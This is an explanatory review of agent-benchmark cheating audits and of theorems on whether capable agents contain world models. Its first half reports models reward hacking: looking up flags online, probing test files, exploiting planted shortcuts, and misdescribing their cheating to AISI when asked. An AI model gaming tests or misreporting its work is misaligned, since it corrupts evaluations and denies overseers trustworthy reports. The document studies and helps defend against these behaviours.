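Cybench is a benchmark made from hacking competitions in which contestants exploit a vulnerable program to find a secret string, the flag. Contestants often publish their solutions, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the flag. Three audits of Cybench produced cheating rates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

The lowest figure, 0.3%, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in November 2025 searched its old logs for 40 Cybench tasks. It found four runs in which a model had solved a task by looking up the answer, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each log went to three AI reviewers that knew the intended solution and rated their confidence that the model had cheated. People then checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman describe the 0.3% as a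 lower bound.

The highest figure comes from *Every Model Cheats*, a 2026 paper from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. They also cite the middle figure, which comes from *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues.

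| Audit | Runs in the denominator | What counted as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | All logs, including failures | Solving the task with an answer found online | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 464 successful runs | Solving it with a published solution or by overwriting tests | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 210 successful runs | Passing a run that contained any sign of cheating | 37.1% |
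| The same 78 passes | All 506 runs | As above | 15.4% |

Dreadnode's rate falls by more than half when calculated with the same kind of denominator as CAISI's, but it is still about fifty times as high. The models Dreadnode tested were newer and had dedicated web search tools, while those CAISI tested had to reach the web through general programming tools. Kouremetis and colleagues also used a much wider definition, which included searching for a competition's name, even if the search found nothing useful, and trying to read the flag from the test's own files.

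They suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. This does not explain the gap with CAISI. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI did not tell models in its Cybench instructions at the time that looking up flags was forbidden.

As with the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, many of these passes apparently did not depend on cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately. For the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, passes involving cheating fell from 75 to 30, but total passes fell only from 205 to 204. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes in the original test. With the instruction, it passed 20 tasks without detected cheating.

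Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. With the instruction, however, the model passed 11 tasks, 9 of them cleanly, so it apparently could have solved most of these tasks without cheating. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and chance alone can change a model's total by about four tasks, so small differences mean little. But the share of passes that involve cheating is clearly a poor estimate of *G*.

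### Asking an agent whether it cheated

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it tested for cheating had cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security tasks that had a defined scope and explicit rules, unlike those in Dreadnode's first condition. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* reports that AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each.

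GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's test, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with no instructions against cheating and on 8.7% with a severe warning. The two tests also used different tasks, but even one model clearly has no fixed cheating rate.

When AISI then asked the models what they had done, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning that models wrote while working was not a reliable guide either. It often left out the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

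An auditor has to look at what the agent did. AISI used another language model to check every trace for cheating and tested this monitor on known examples. AISI still treats the amount of cheating it found as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Auditors of an ordinary benchmark do not know in advance where the leaks are, so some researchers plant a shortcut and record which agents take it.

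In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents data and asked them to write a program that makes predictions from it. The agents could check their program's score on a public test set as often as they liked. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether the program worked on new data.

In one task, each record comes from a particular source, such as a device, and has 50 measurements. The number to be predicted has three parts:

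target = part that depends on the measurements + fixed offset for the device + noise

The offset is unrelated to the measurements, so no program can predict it for a new device. But the devices in the public test also appear in the training data, so an agent can estimate each offset by averaging that device's known targets. This improves the public score but not the score on the hidden test, where all the devices are new.

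In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training records, with identical targets. In the third, the labels are random coin flips. Without cheating, an agent can score above 50% only by luck, and it should report that it found no pattern.

Across seven agents, AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with devices, 72.5% for the one with near-copies, and 16.3% for the coin flips. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, partly because it logged no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%, still the lowest but close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

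Some of this may not be cheating. Averaging a device's past readings is sensible if the program will later be used on the same devices, and half the runs included no instruction to make the program work on new ones. The judges could also class a run as hacking because its score collapsed on the hidden test, even if the agent hadn't meant to exploit anything.

However, the rate was still 54.0% in runs where the instructions warned against such shortcuts. Prasad and colleagues also found that, in the runs both judges had flagged, six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time, though they often just described it as a successful strategy.

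Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made detection simpler by planting shortcuts and having software record whether an agent used one, so no AI judge was needed. The agents played text games such as Wordle and could also browse a simulated set of files. The shortcuts hidden there included the solution to the game and, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Across 12 models, agents used at least one shortcut in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs.

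This removes the judge's errors, but opening the solution file counts as a hack whether or not the agent uses the solution, so a merely curious agent would count too. Still, Roth and colleagues found that most models took shortcuts more often as the games got harder, which suggests that many did so to win. In longer runs of Wordle, a model that had taken the shortcut once almost always took it again.

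Three models took part in both of these tests and in Dreadnode's.

| Model | Cybench, no rule against cheating | BaitBench, no validity rule | Text games, average of four shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 62.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% | 73.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 66.1% | 20.2% |

A different model has the highest rate in each column. How often a model takes shortcuts seems to depend heavily on the kind of shortcut, so a low rate on one planted test is weak evidence that the model will behave well on another.

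The same caution applies to CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, which measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 (the lowest), 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

These rates can't be used to judge whether some other benchmark is sound. A model that usually takes shortcuts will still get an accurate score on a test that has none. Misleading scores are also possible when a model rarely takes shortcuts, as happened with the empty summary.

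### Instructions and reflection

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues tried two versions of this instruction. The standard version told models to solve each task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved without cheating |
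|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

The severe instruction cut attempts to cheat by about three quarters, but eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating. Models cheated by searching the web on 25 tasks, down from 161, but they probed the test's own files and systems on 20 tasks, up from 15. Seven models that had not probed them before began to do so.

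A few models seemed to get worse when given instructions. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 tasks with no instruction, 16 with the standard instruction and none with the severe one. Kouremetis (2026) wrote in *Every Model Cheats*, a shorter version on Dreadnode's blog, that instructions had backfired for four models. The full paper, however, finds that the increases are not distinguishable from chance. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, but it coincided with unusually long sessions and was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

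Instructions did much less in BaitBench. A warning against the planted kinds of shortcut lowered the average rate by 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for much of this, with a drop of 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3. The warning may have had less effect than "do not search for the solution" because that instruction forbids an action an agent can easily recognise. To follow BaitBench's rule, the agent has to notice that an ordinary-looking statistical method depends on overlapping data.

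In some runs, Prasad and colleagues also had agents judge the validity of each experiment and briefly justify the verdict. In a small preliminary study on a different task, an instruction to keep a log of experiments had seemed to stop cheating, which occurred in none of three runs with the instruction and two of three without it. The effect did not carry over to BaitBench, where agents cheated in 35 of 63 runs without the reflection step (55.6%) and 40 of 71 runs with it (56.3%).

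Clear rules are useful even when agents break them, because a tester can then fairly mark the run as a failure, but they must not forbid too much. CAISI had banned models from looking up any additional information about a software vulnerability. Taken literally, this barred them from downloading the program's source code, which a human researcher would normally inspect. CAISI now permits that and forbids only looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attacks.

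### Isolation and repair

A more reliable remedy is to put the answer out of the agent's reach. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In security tests, agents have legitimate reasons to consult documentation, so CAISI lets them install software and visit approved websites. Kouremetis and colleagues cite the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tool-using tasks without internet access, in which securing the environment reduced exploits by 87.7%.

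Designers can easily hide one copy of an answer and miss another. In an AutoLab task about a simple board game, the agent had to train a very small neural network to classify positions. The designers had isolated the reference solution but left the correct labels for the final test in the agent's workspace. Shao and colleagues found no proof that the agent had used them. They argue that the labels should be moved anyway, because a test should not depend on the agent choosing to ignore them.

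BenchJack, the scanning tool from Wang and colleagues, looks for such weaknesses before anyone runs the benchmark. It works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for eight types of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how bad it is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect one task each.

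Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack scanned the repaired versions, it often found new ones. Only four of the repairs more than halved the share of tasks that it could exploit. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The problems that were harder to fix came from basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a patch could not undo.

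The researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where the first repair had worked well. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Other benchmarks, where the first repair was less effective, would probably do worse. A more capable agent might also find exploits that BenchJack missed, even on the two benchmarks that reached zero.

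A benchmark that resists exploits can still be a poor test. SWE-Bench Pro was one of the four, and two months later OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, as described earlier. Repairing its defences against cheating would not fix vague task descriptions or checks that reject good solutions.

An agent may also pass honestly but by luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested recorded passes for whether the grader would give the same result again, whether the agent had computed its answer or taken it from a legitimate source, whether its final report was true, and whether its score stayed in the same range over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and the rest failed most often because the result changed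 between runs.

Some of the other 77.4% of passes on Agents' Last Exam may have been deserved. Sediqin and colleagues also rejected a pass if they could not rerun the grader on the saved files, even when nothing suggested that the agent had done anything wrong. Their check on where an answer came from can also miss a made-up number if the agent writes it into a program and runs it, because the number then looks like the result of a calculation.

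## What success proves in theory: the theorems of 2025 and 2026

If an agent always passes a test that leaks nothing, must it have a model of its environment? Tolman and the stimulus-response psychologists disagreed about this for rats, and AI researchers have had a similar dispute. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that can keep looking at the world doesn't need an internal copy, and all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of perceiving and acting.

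Others held that an agent needs an internal model to pursue goals flexibly, because it has to compare actions it hasn't yet taken. Richens and colleagues think experience has largely supported Brooks, since agents without an explicit model can now do a wide range of tasks. But an agent may learn a model that nobody built into it. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

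In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine an approximate world model.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state in full and never chooses its actions at random.

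The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning a tester can give it different goals. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A tester can put these goals in a sequence and join sequences with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs in the right order or find an engineer and report the fault.

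Two numbers describe the agent's capability. The goal depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence it can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth *n*, so δ rises to 1 if the agent has no chance of achieving even one of the achievable goals.

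### Reading the odds from an agent's choices

Suppose one cell of the five-by-five grid has a slippery floor, so that moving right from it works with an unknown probability *P*. Richens and colleagues found a way to estimate *P* without watching the agent attempt the move.

The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. Either it moves left first and then at most *k* of ten attempts at the slippery move succeed, or it moves up first and more than *k* succeed. The agent has to return to the slippery cell between attempts, but it has no time limit. Since it can't influence how many attempts succeed, its first move is in effect a prediction of whether more than *k* will.

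If *P* is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. The best agent therefore starts by moving up for every *k* from 0 to 6, and left from 7 onwards. The tester raises *k* until the first move changes, at 7, then subtracts a half and divides by ten to estimate *P* as 0.65.

An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong point only if the two bets have similar chances of success there. If it still bet on the higher number at *k* = 7, its chance of success would be only 62% of the best agent's. An agent with a δ of 0.1 can't fall that far short, so it also has to switch at 7. An agent with a δ of 0.4 could wait until 8, which would change the estimate to 0.75.

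The tester can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state to recover the whole world model. The procedure works for any agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it requires no access to the agent's internals.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 limits how wrong the estimate, written *P̂*, can be when *n* is greater than 1:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

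Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for making the move and one for where it leads, and the opening bet uses one more, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. The table gives the largest possible error for *P* = 0.5, where the bound is loosest.

| Goal depth *n* | Attempts | Error bound, δ = 0.1 | Error bound, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
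| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A bound of 0.75 is worthless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability requires no knowledge of the environment and is never off by more than 0.5. At a depth of 101, the bound is informative even for an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best agent's success rate. Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate as long as δ stays below 1.

The bound is less informative for rare events. With *P* = 0.01, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can reach 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so such an agent might treat the event as impossible. If an action's result is certain, as on the ordinary grid, the bound is zero and the agent's choices reveal the result exactly.

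### Agents that fail some goals completely

Real agents often do well at most goals but fail completely at a few, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound infinite. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that broke the assumption, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned about the environment from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and at every level of experience they failed some goals completely.

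The procedure still worked fairly well. At a goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the depth to 600 lowered these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031, probably because the agents planned their actions with their own learned models, so the procedure could recover only what those models contained, including their mistakes.

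This also means the experiment confirms only that the procedure finds a model in agents built to have one. It did not test the more interesting question of whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one anyway.

### Goals for the next step only

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at a depth of 1, which could mean either that agents at that depth need no model or that the proof is too weak to show that they have one. Theorem 2 settles this for agents that care only about the result of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its choices give no information about the size of any transition probability.

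This is because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will move right if that works 90% of the time and moving up works 20%, but also if the figures are 51% and 50%. If all actions work equally often, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any shared probability from 0 to 1.

### Chance, hidden states and average scores

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that settled every bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing about the odds. The error bound is also looser. For *P* = 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and 50 attempts, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

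Cifuentes also proved that the result holds when the agent can't fully see what state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After the opening bet, the agent can move at random until it has made all its attempts, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It only needs to know which side of the bet is more likely to win.

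So the proof relies on agents knowing the probabilities, not on their ability to navigate. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. If the goals were defined in terms of what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

In the same paper, Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. These goals have only two alternatives, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row. The original goals combine every possible order of successes and failures, so the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of attempts.

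*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaced the limit on every goal with a limit on the average failure rate across a set of either-or goals. This is closer to an ordinary benchmark score and allows the agent to fail some goals completely. But longer goals no longer remove all the error. With an average failure rate of 0.1, the theorem can't guarantee an average error below about 0.1, because the agent may be completely wrong about some transitions.

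Nayebi also proved that if two histories leave an agent with the same memory but call for opposite bets, the agent must do badly on at least one of them. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to remember distinctions that matter for the goals it faces, but not distinctions that those goals never test.

In a badly balanced test, where one answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives that answer will have a low failure rate without predicting anything. For hidden-state environments, Nayebi therefore requires each of the two answers to be clearly right in a fair share of cases. The empty-response agent in τ-bench benefited from a milder imbalance.

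### Reading an agent's values

A tester who can look inside an agent may need far fewer goals. Many agents store estimates of the reward that will follow each action in each state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-learning, a method that infers a world model from these estimates. It starts with a guess at the model and adjusts the guess until the rewards it predicts match the agent's estimates.

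A single ordinary goal may not be enough to determine the model. On the five-by-five grid, the cell to the right of the start and the cell above it are both seven moves from the top right corner. If the only reward is for reaching that corner, an agent will value both cells equally. A tester who knows the values can tell that moving right brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of the two cells it leads to.

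The ambiguity disappears if every cell has a different value, for instance because each gives a slightly different reward. The value of a move then identifies where it leads. Letcher and colleagues use this to prove that a single goal is almost always enough in a finite environment without randomness, provided its rewards are not specially arranged. With randomness, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

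In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a grid of four connected rooms, nearly perfect recovery of the model took one goal when moves were reliable, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the environment could teleport it. These agents had learned values but no explicit model, so this is better evidence than the 2025 experiment that a model can arise without anyone building it in.

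In another test, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions, and extracted a model from the agent's values. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model to make the arm reach particular speeds. These policies were nearly optimal, so although the agent had trained only on positions, its values contained enough information for the speed tasks too.

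### What the theorems imply about goal cues

Richens and colleagues do not discuss goal cues, so what follows is an inference from their premises and not a result in their paper.

An agent that succeeds at one fixed goal does not meet the premise. On the five-by-five grid, the fixed-route agent never reaches a goal in the top left corner, although the best agent always would. Its δ is therefore 1, and its perfect score in training implies nothing about whether it has a world model. The same applies to a CoinRun agent that has only had to reach the right-hand end.

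A handful of goals would not be enough either. With 25 cells and four moves, there are 2,500 combinations of cell, move and next cell, and the tester has to pose either-or goals about each one. None of the mazes, games or coding tests described earlier posed nearly that many goals.

Making a maze harder doesn't increase the depth of the goal, because depth is the number of sub-goals, not steps. "Reach the exit" has a depth of 1 whether the route takes eight moves or eight thousand. Without a deadline, an agent wandering at random would eventually reach the exit of any finite maze in which it couldn't get permanently stuck. A time limit makes the task much harder, but the theorem doesn't cover the timed task, because the theorem's goals have no time limits of that kind.

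Hints that depend on the goal cause a different problem, because they can make an agent appear to meet the premise. Suppose someone with an accurate map reads each goal and projects an arrow onto the floor showing the agent's next move. An agent that only follows arrows could achieve any goal as reliably as the person with the map. It would also place all the right bets, because the arrow would show it the right opening move. The tester would recover an accurate world model, but that model would reflect the map owner's knowledge rather than the agent's.

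The theorem's setting excludes this case because the agent receives only the goal and the history of states and actions, and the environment behaves the same way whatever the goal is. If the tester treats the agent and the map owner as one system, the theorem applies to that system but doesn't show which of the two has the model.

A tester can therefore classify a cue by changing only the goal and seeing whether the cue changes too. The skyline in MERLIN's rooms did not change with the goal, so it was an ordinary part of the environment. The light on the grid moves with the goal, so whoever moves it supplies some of the knowledge. Official fixes left in a project's version history are an extreme case, because each one fits a particular bug and comes from a programmer who has already solved it.

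### A recoverable model and a model in use

The main objection to the 2025 theorem is that the agent may not store or use the model that someone can recover from its choices. For example, a huge table could list the right first move for every either-or goal. The tester could extract accurate probabilities from this table, even though it does no planning, like the tic-tac-toe table described earlier.

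Richens and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say the theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference record for Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) gives the title as *General agents need world models*, but the paper itself has "contain" instead of "need". "Contain" fits the theorem better, since "need" could suggest that agents must consult a model to act.

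Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, go further in separating models from mechanisms. Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Researchers have since built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. On their account, the observer imposes this model from outside, and it may be trivial.

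Richens and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the charge of triviality. They criticise the 1970 theorem themselves, because it would count an agent that does the same thing in every state as a model of its environment. Their own theorem requires the recovered probabilities to be close to the true ones, which anyone who knows the environment can check. An observer could attribute beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but could not extract accurate probabilities from its choices. The accuracy cannot come from the extraction procedure either, because the procedure is not trained, unlike the decoder that drew floor plans from the memories of blind agents.

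The answer shows that the information is real, but not that the agent uses it. This matters if the environment changes. An agent that plans with a model and an agent that looks up answers in a table could both meet the theorem's conditions. If a new wall then appears, the first can update its model, while the second would need a new table.

The theorem also can't show that an agent lacks a model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a good model and still fail at many goals because it plans badly, and their procedure may then miss that model.

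## Testing a world model directly, and how the goal leaks into that test

Inferring a world model from an agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues proposed, takes thousands of specially built goals. A more direct approach is to let the agent explore an environment without a goal and then question it about how the environment works. No cue can point to the goal during exploration, because the agent doesn't have a goal yet. A goal can still distort the result if the question contains its own answer, or if the model learned only from runs with the same goal.

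### A street map learned from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a neural network could learn a street map from directions alone. They converted Manhattan taxi rides into lists of the origin, the destination and then each move, such as north or south-west. They trained the type of network used in language models to predict the next move. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

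All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every move they predicted followed a real street. When the shortest-route network planned trips between new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

But making legal moves can be very easy. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect 4 board with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, on which the players drop discs until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

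The researchers therefore devised two harder tests. The compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations for both. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network can identify the continuations that are legal after one route but not the other.

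The shortest-route network scored 0.10 for compression, on a scale from 0 to 1, and identified only 20% of the continuations that distinguish two situations. The random-walk network identified nearly all of them but scored only 0.50 for compression.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

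The same weakness appeared in a test with detours. When random detours replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's moves, 69% of its routes remained valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 8% did. The random-walk network did far better, with 97% of routes valid when half the moves were detours and 74% when three quarters were. Its training routes included many streets that a sensible driver would not choose, which is presumably why it could recover from a wrong turn.

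### A good map and a lost taxi

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They identified a pattern of internal activity for each intersection and used these patterns to read the taxi's position during new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least 90% of the time. In another test, they recovered the intersection that a given move leads to, and were right in 89.2% of cases.

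They also tested whether the network used this information by replacing the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for another intersection that was also one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. This is evidence that the network uses its map, and the theorems about agents' choices can't provide such evidence.

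The network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small space, so they overlap. If the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. This happened mostly on long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training.

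When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression score is still well below 1, so the correction did not remove all the errors, but a bad map is no longer the best explanation for them.

The original conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes. The same method could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from one network and 17.1% from the other, though both represented the direction of the destination. So the network that produced nearly perfect routes had a poor map, while the one with a good map produced wandering routes like those in its training examples.

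Vafa and other co-authors published a follow-up in 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* According to Beckmann and colleagues, it found that such networks tend to group together situations that allow the same next moves, and it criticized this tendency. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk network, where it was partly an advantage. A network that fails to distinguish two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal move, and may determine its location before the mistake matters.

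### Exploring first and answering later

The taxi networks learned from routes the researchers gave them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure in which the agent chooses what to try. The agent first explores an environment without rewards and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of question will follow but not the question itself, and it decides when to move on to a separate test phase.

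The researchers compare this to knowing a kitchen. Someone who cooks there regularly can guess when the food in a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan a meal. AutumnBench, their first benchmark of this kind, has a type of question for each of these abilities:

- For prediction, the agent watches a recording with parts of the picture hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
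- For change detection, the agent acts in a version of the environment in which one rule changes at some point, and has to identify when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an answer that is too early.
- For planning, the agent has to bring part of the environment into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.

AutumnBench's 43 environments are small grids of coloured cells. One is a treasure hunt with an unreliable distance sensor, and others imitate growing plants or building sandcastles. Each environment has three questions, for a total of 129 tasks. The agent is told the goal once the test phase begins, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, which the next section covers.

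People scored 90.2% overall. OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, the highest of the five models in the original comparison. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9%. All these models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

| Type of question | Random choices | o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 16.7% | 27.9% | 44.2% |
| Change detection | – | 22.2% | 19.8% |
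| Planning | 39.9% | 32.6% | 55.8% |

On the planning tasks, the random agent reached the required arrangement 39.9% of the time without learning anything, using up to 1,000 steps per task. All five of the original models scored lower, though they may have taken far fewer steps. Even so, a planning success in AutumnBench is weak evidence of a world model unless random actions rarely solve the task. In 13 of the planning tasks, the random agent never succeeded.

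The human score also overstates typical human performance. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score because many participants seemed not to be trying very hard. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives humans a full score if about a quarter of them succeeded, whereas each model had a single attempt. People also saw a moving picture, while the models received grids of colour names as text, so part of the gap may come from the format.

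A low score also doesn't prove that an agent lacks a world model. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the actual rules of every environment and could simulate them, yet it did worse than people on all three types of question. For planning, it could search only ten moves ahead, so it could miss longer solutions.

### What people did differently

One possible reason for the gap is that the models made less use of resets and deliberate waiting than people did in the exploration phase. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions that people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments.

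People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset as before it, as someone would when rerunning a sequence with one change to test a hypothesis. The models' actions before and after a reset were much less similar.

In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed each arrow key and noted that the left key moved a blue cell to the right, while the other three moved it to the left. It checked whether the grid changed by itself, but used a command meant for stepping through recordings and concluded that the grid did not change. It recorded no use of the wait action in its notes from the exploration phase. In the test recording, the cell moved without any key being pressed. The model had apparently mistaken the cell's own movements for the effects of its key presses. It could have discovered this by waiting a few steps.

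Warrier and colleagues also measured what share of an environment's rules each agent triggered while exploring. People triggered 92.5% on average, and the models between 69.3% and 82.5%. Most of the models scored higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules. These are correlations, and the researchers say that establishing the cause would require manipulating how agents explore.

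### An instruction that contains the answer

AutumnBench keeps the goal out of the exploration phase, but many world models for robots receive the goal as an input, often as a written instruction. This can spoil a test of what they have learned. *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2026) reports this problem in a test of whether such a model has learned relations like "left of".

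The model took as input a simulated tabletop with four coloured shapes, a push to apply to one of them, and an instruction such as "move the red block to the left of the blue block". It then predicted a point for each of the two named objects, marking where that object would be after the push. From these points, the researchers worked out whether the first object was left of, right of, above or below the second, and compared the result with the scene. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

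The model scored 0.90, and it did about as well in scenes full of duplicate objects, where it should have been hard to tell which ones the instruction referred to. But the instruction named the relation the researchers were scoring, so the model could have placed the points to match the words without using the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested this with two probes. In the first, they withheld the goal by replacing the instruction with zeros and left the pictures and pushes unchanged. The score, averaged over three training runs, fell to 0.27, close to chance. This resembles the trials in which nobody present knew the number on Clever Hans's card. The drop alone is not conclusive, because a blank instruction might disrupt a model that had always received a real one.

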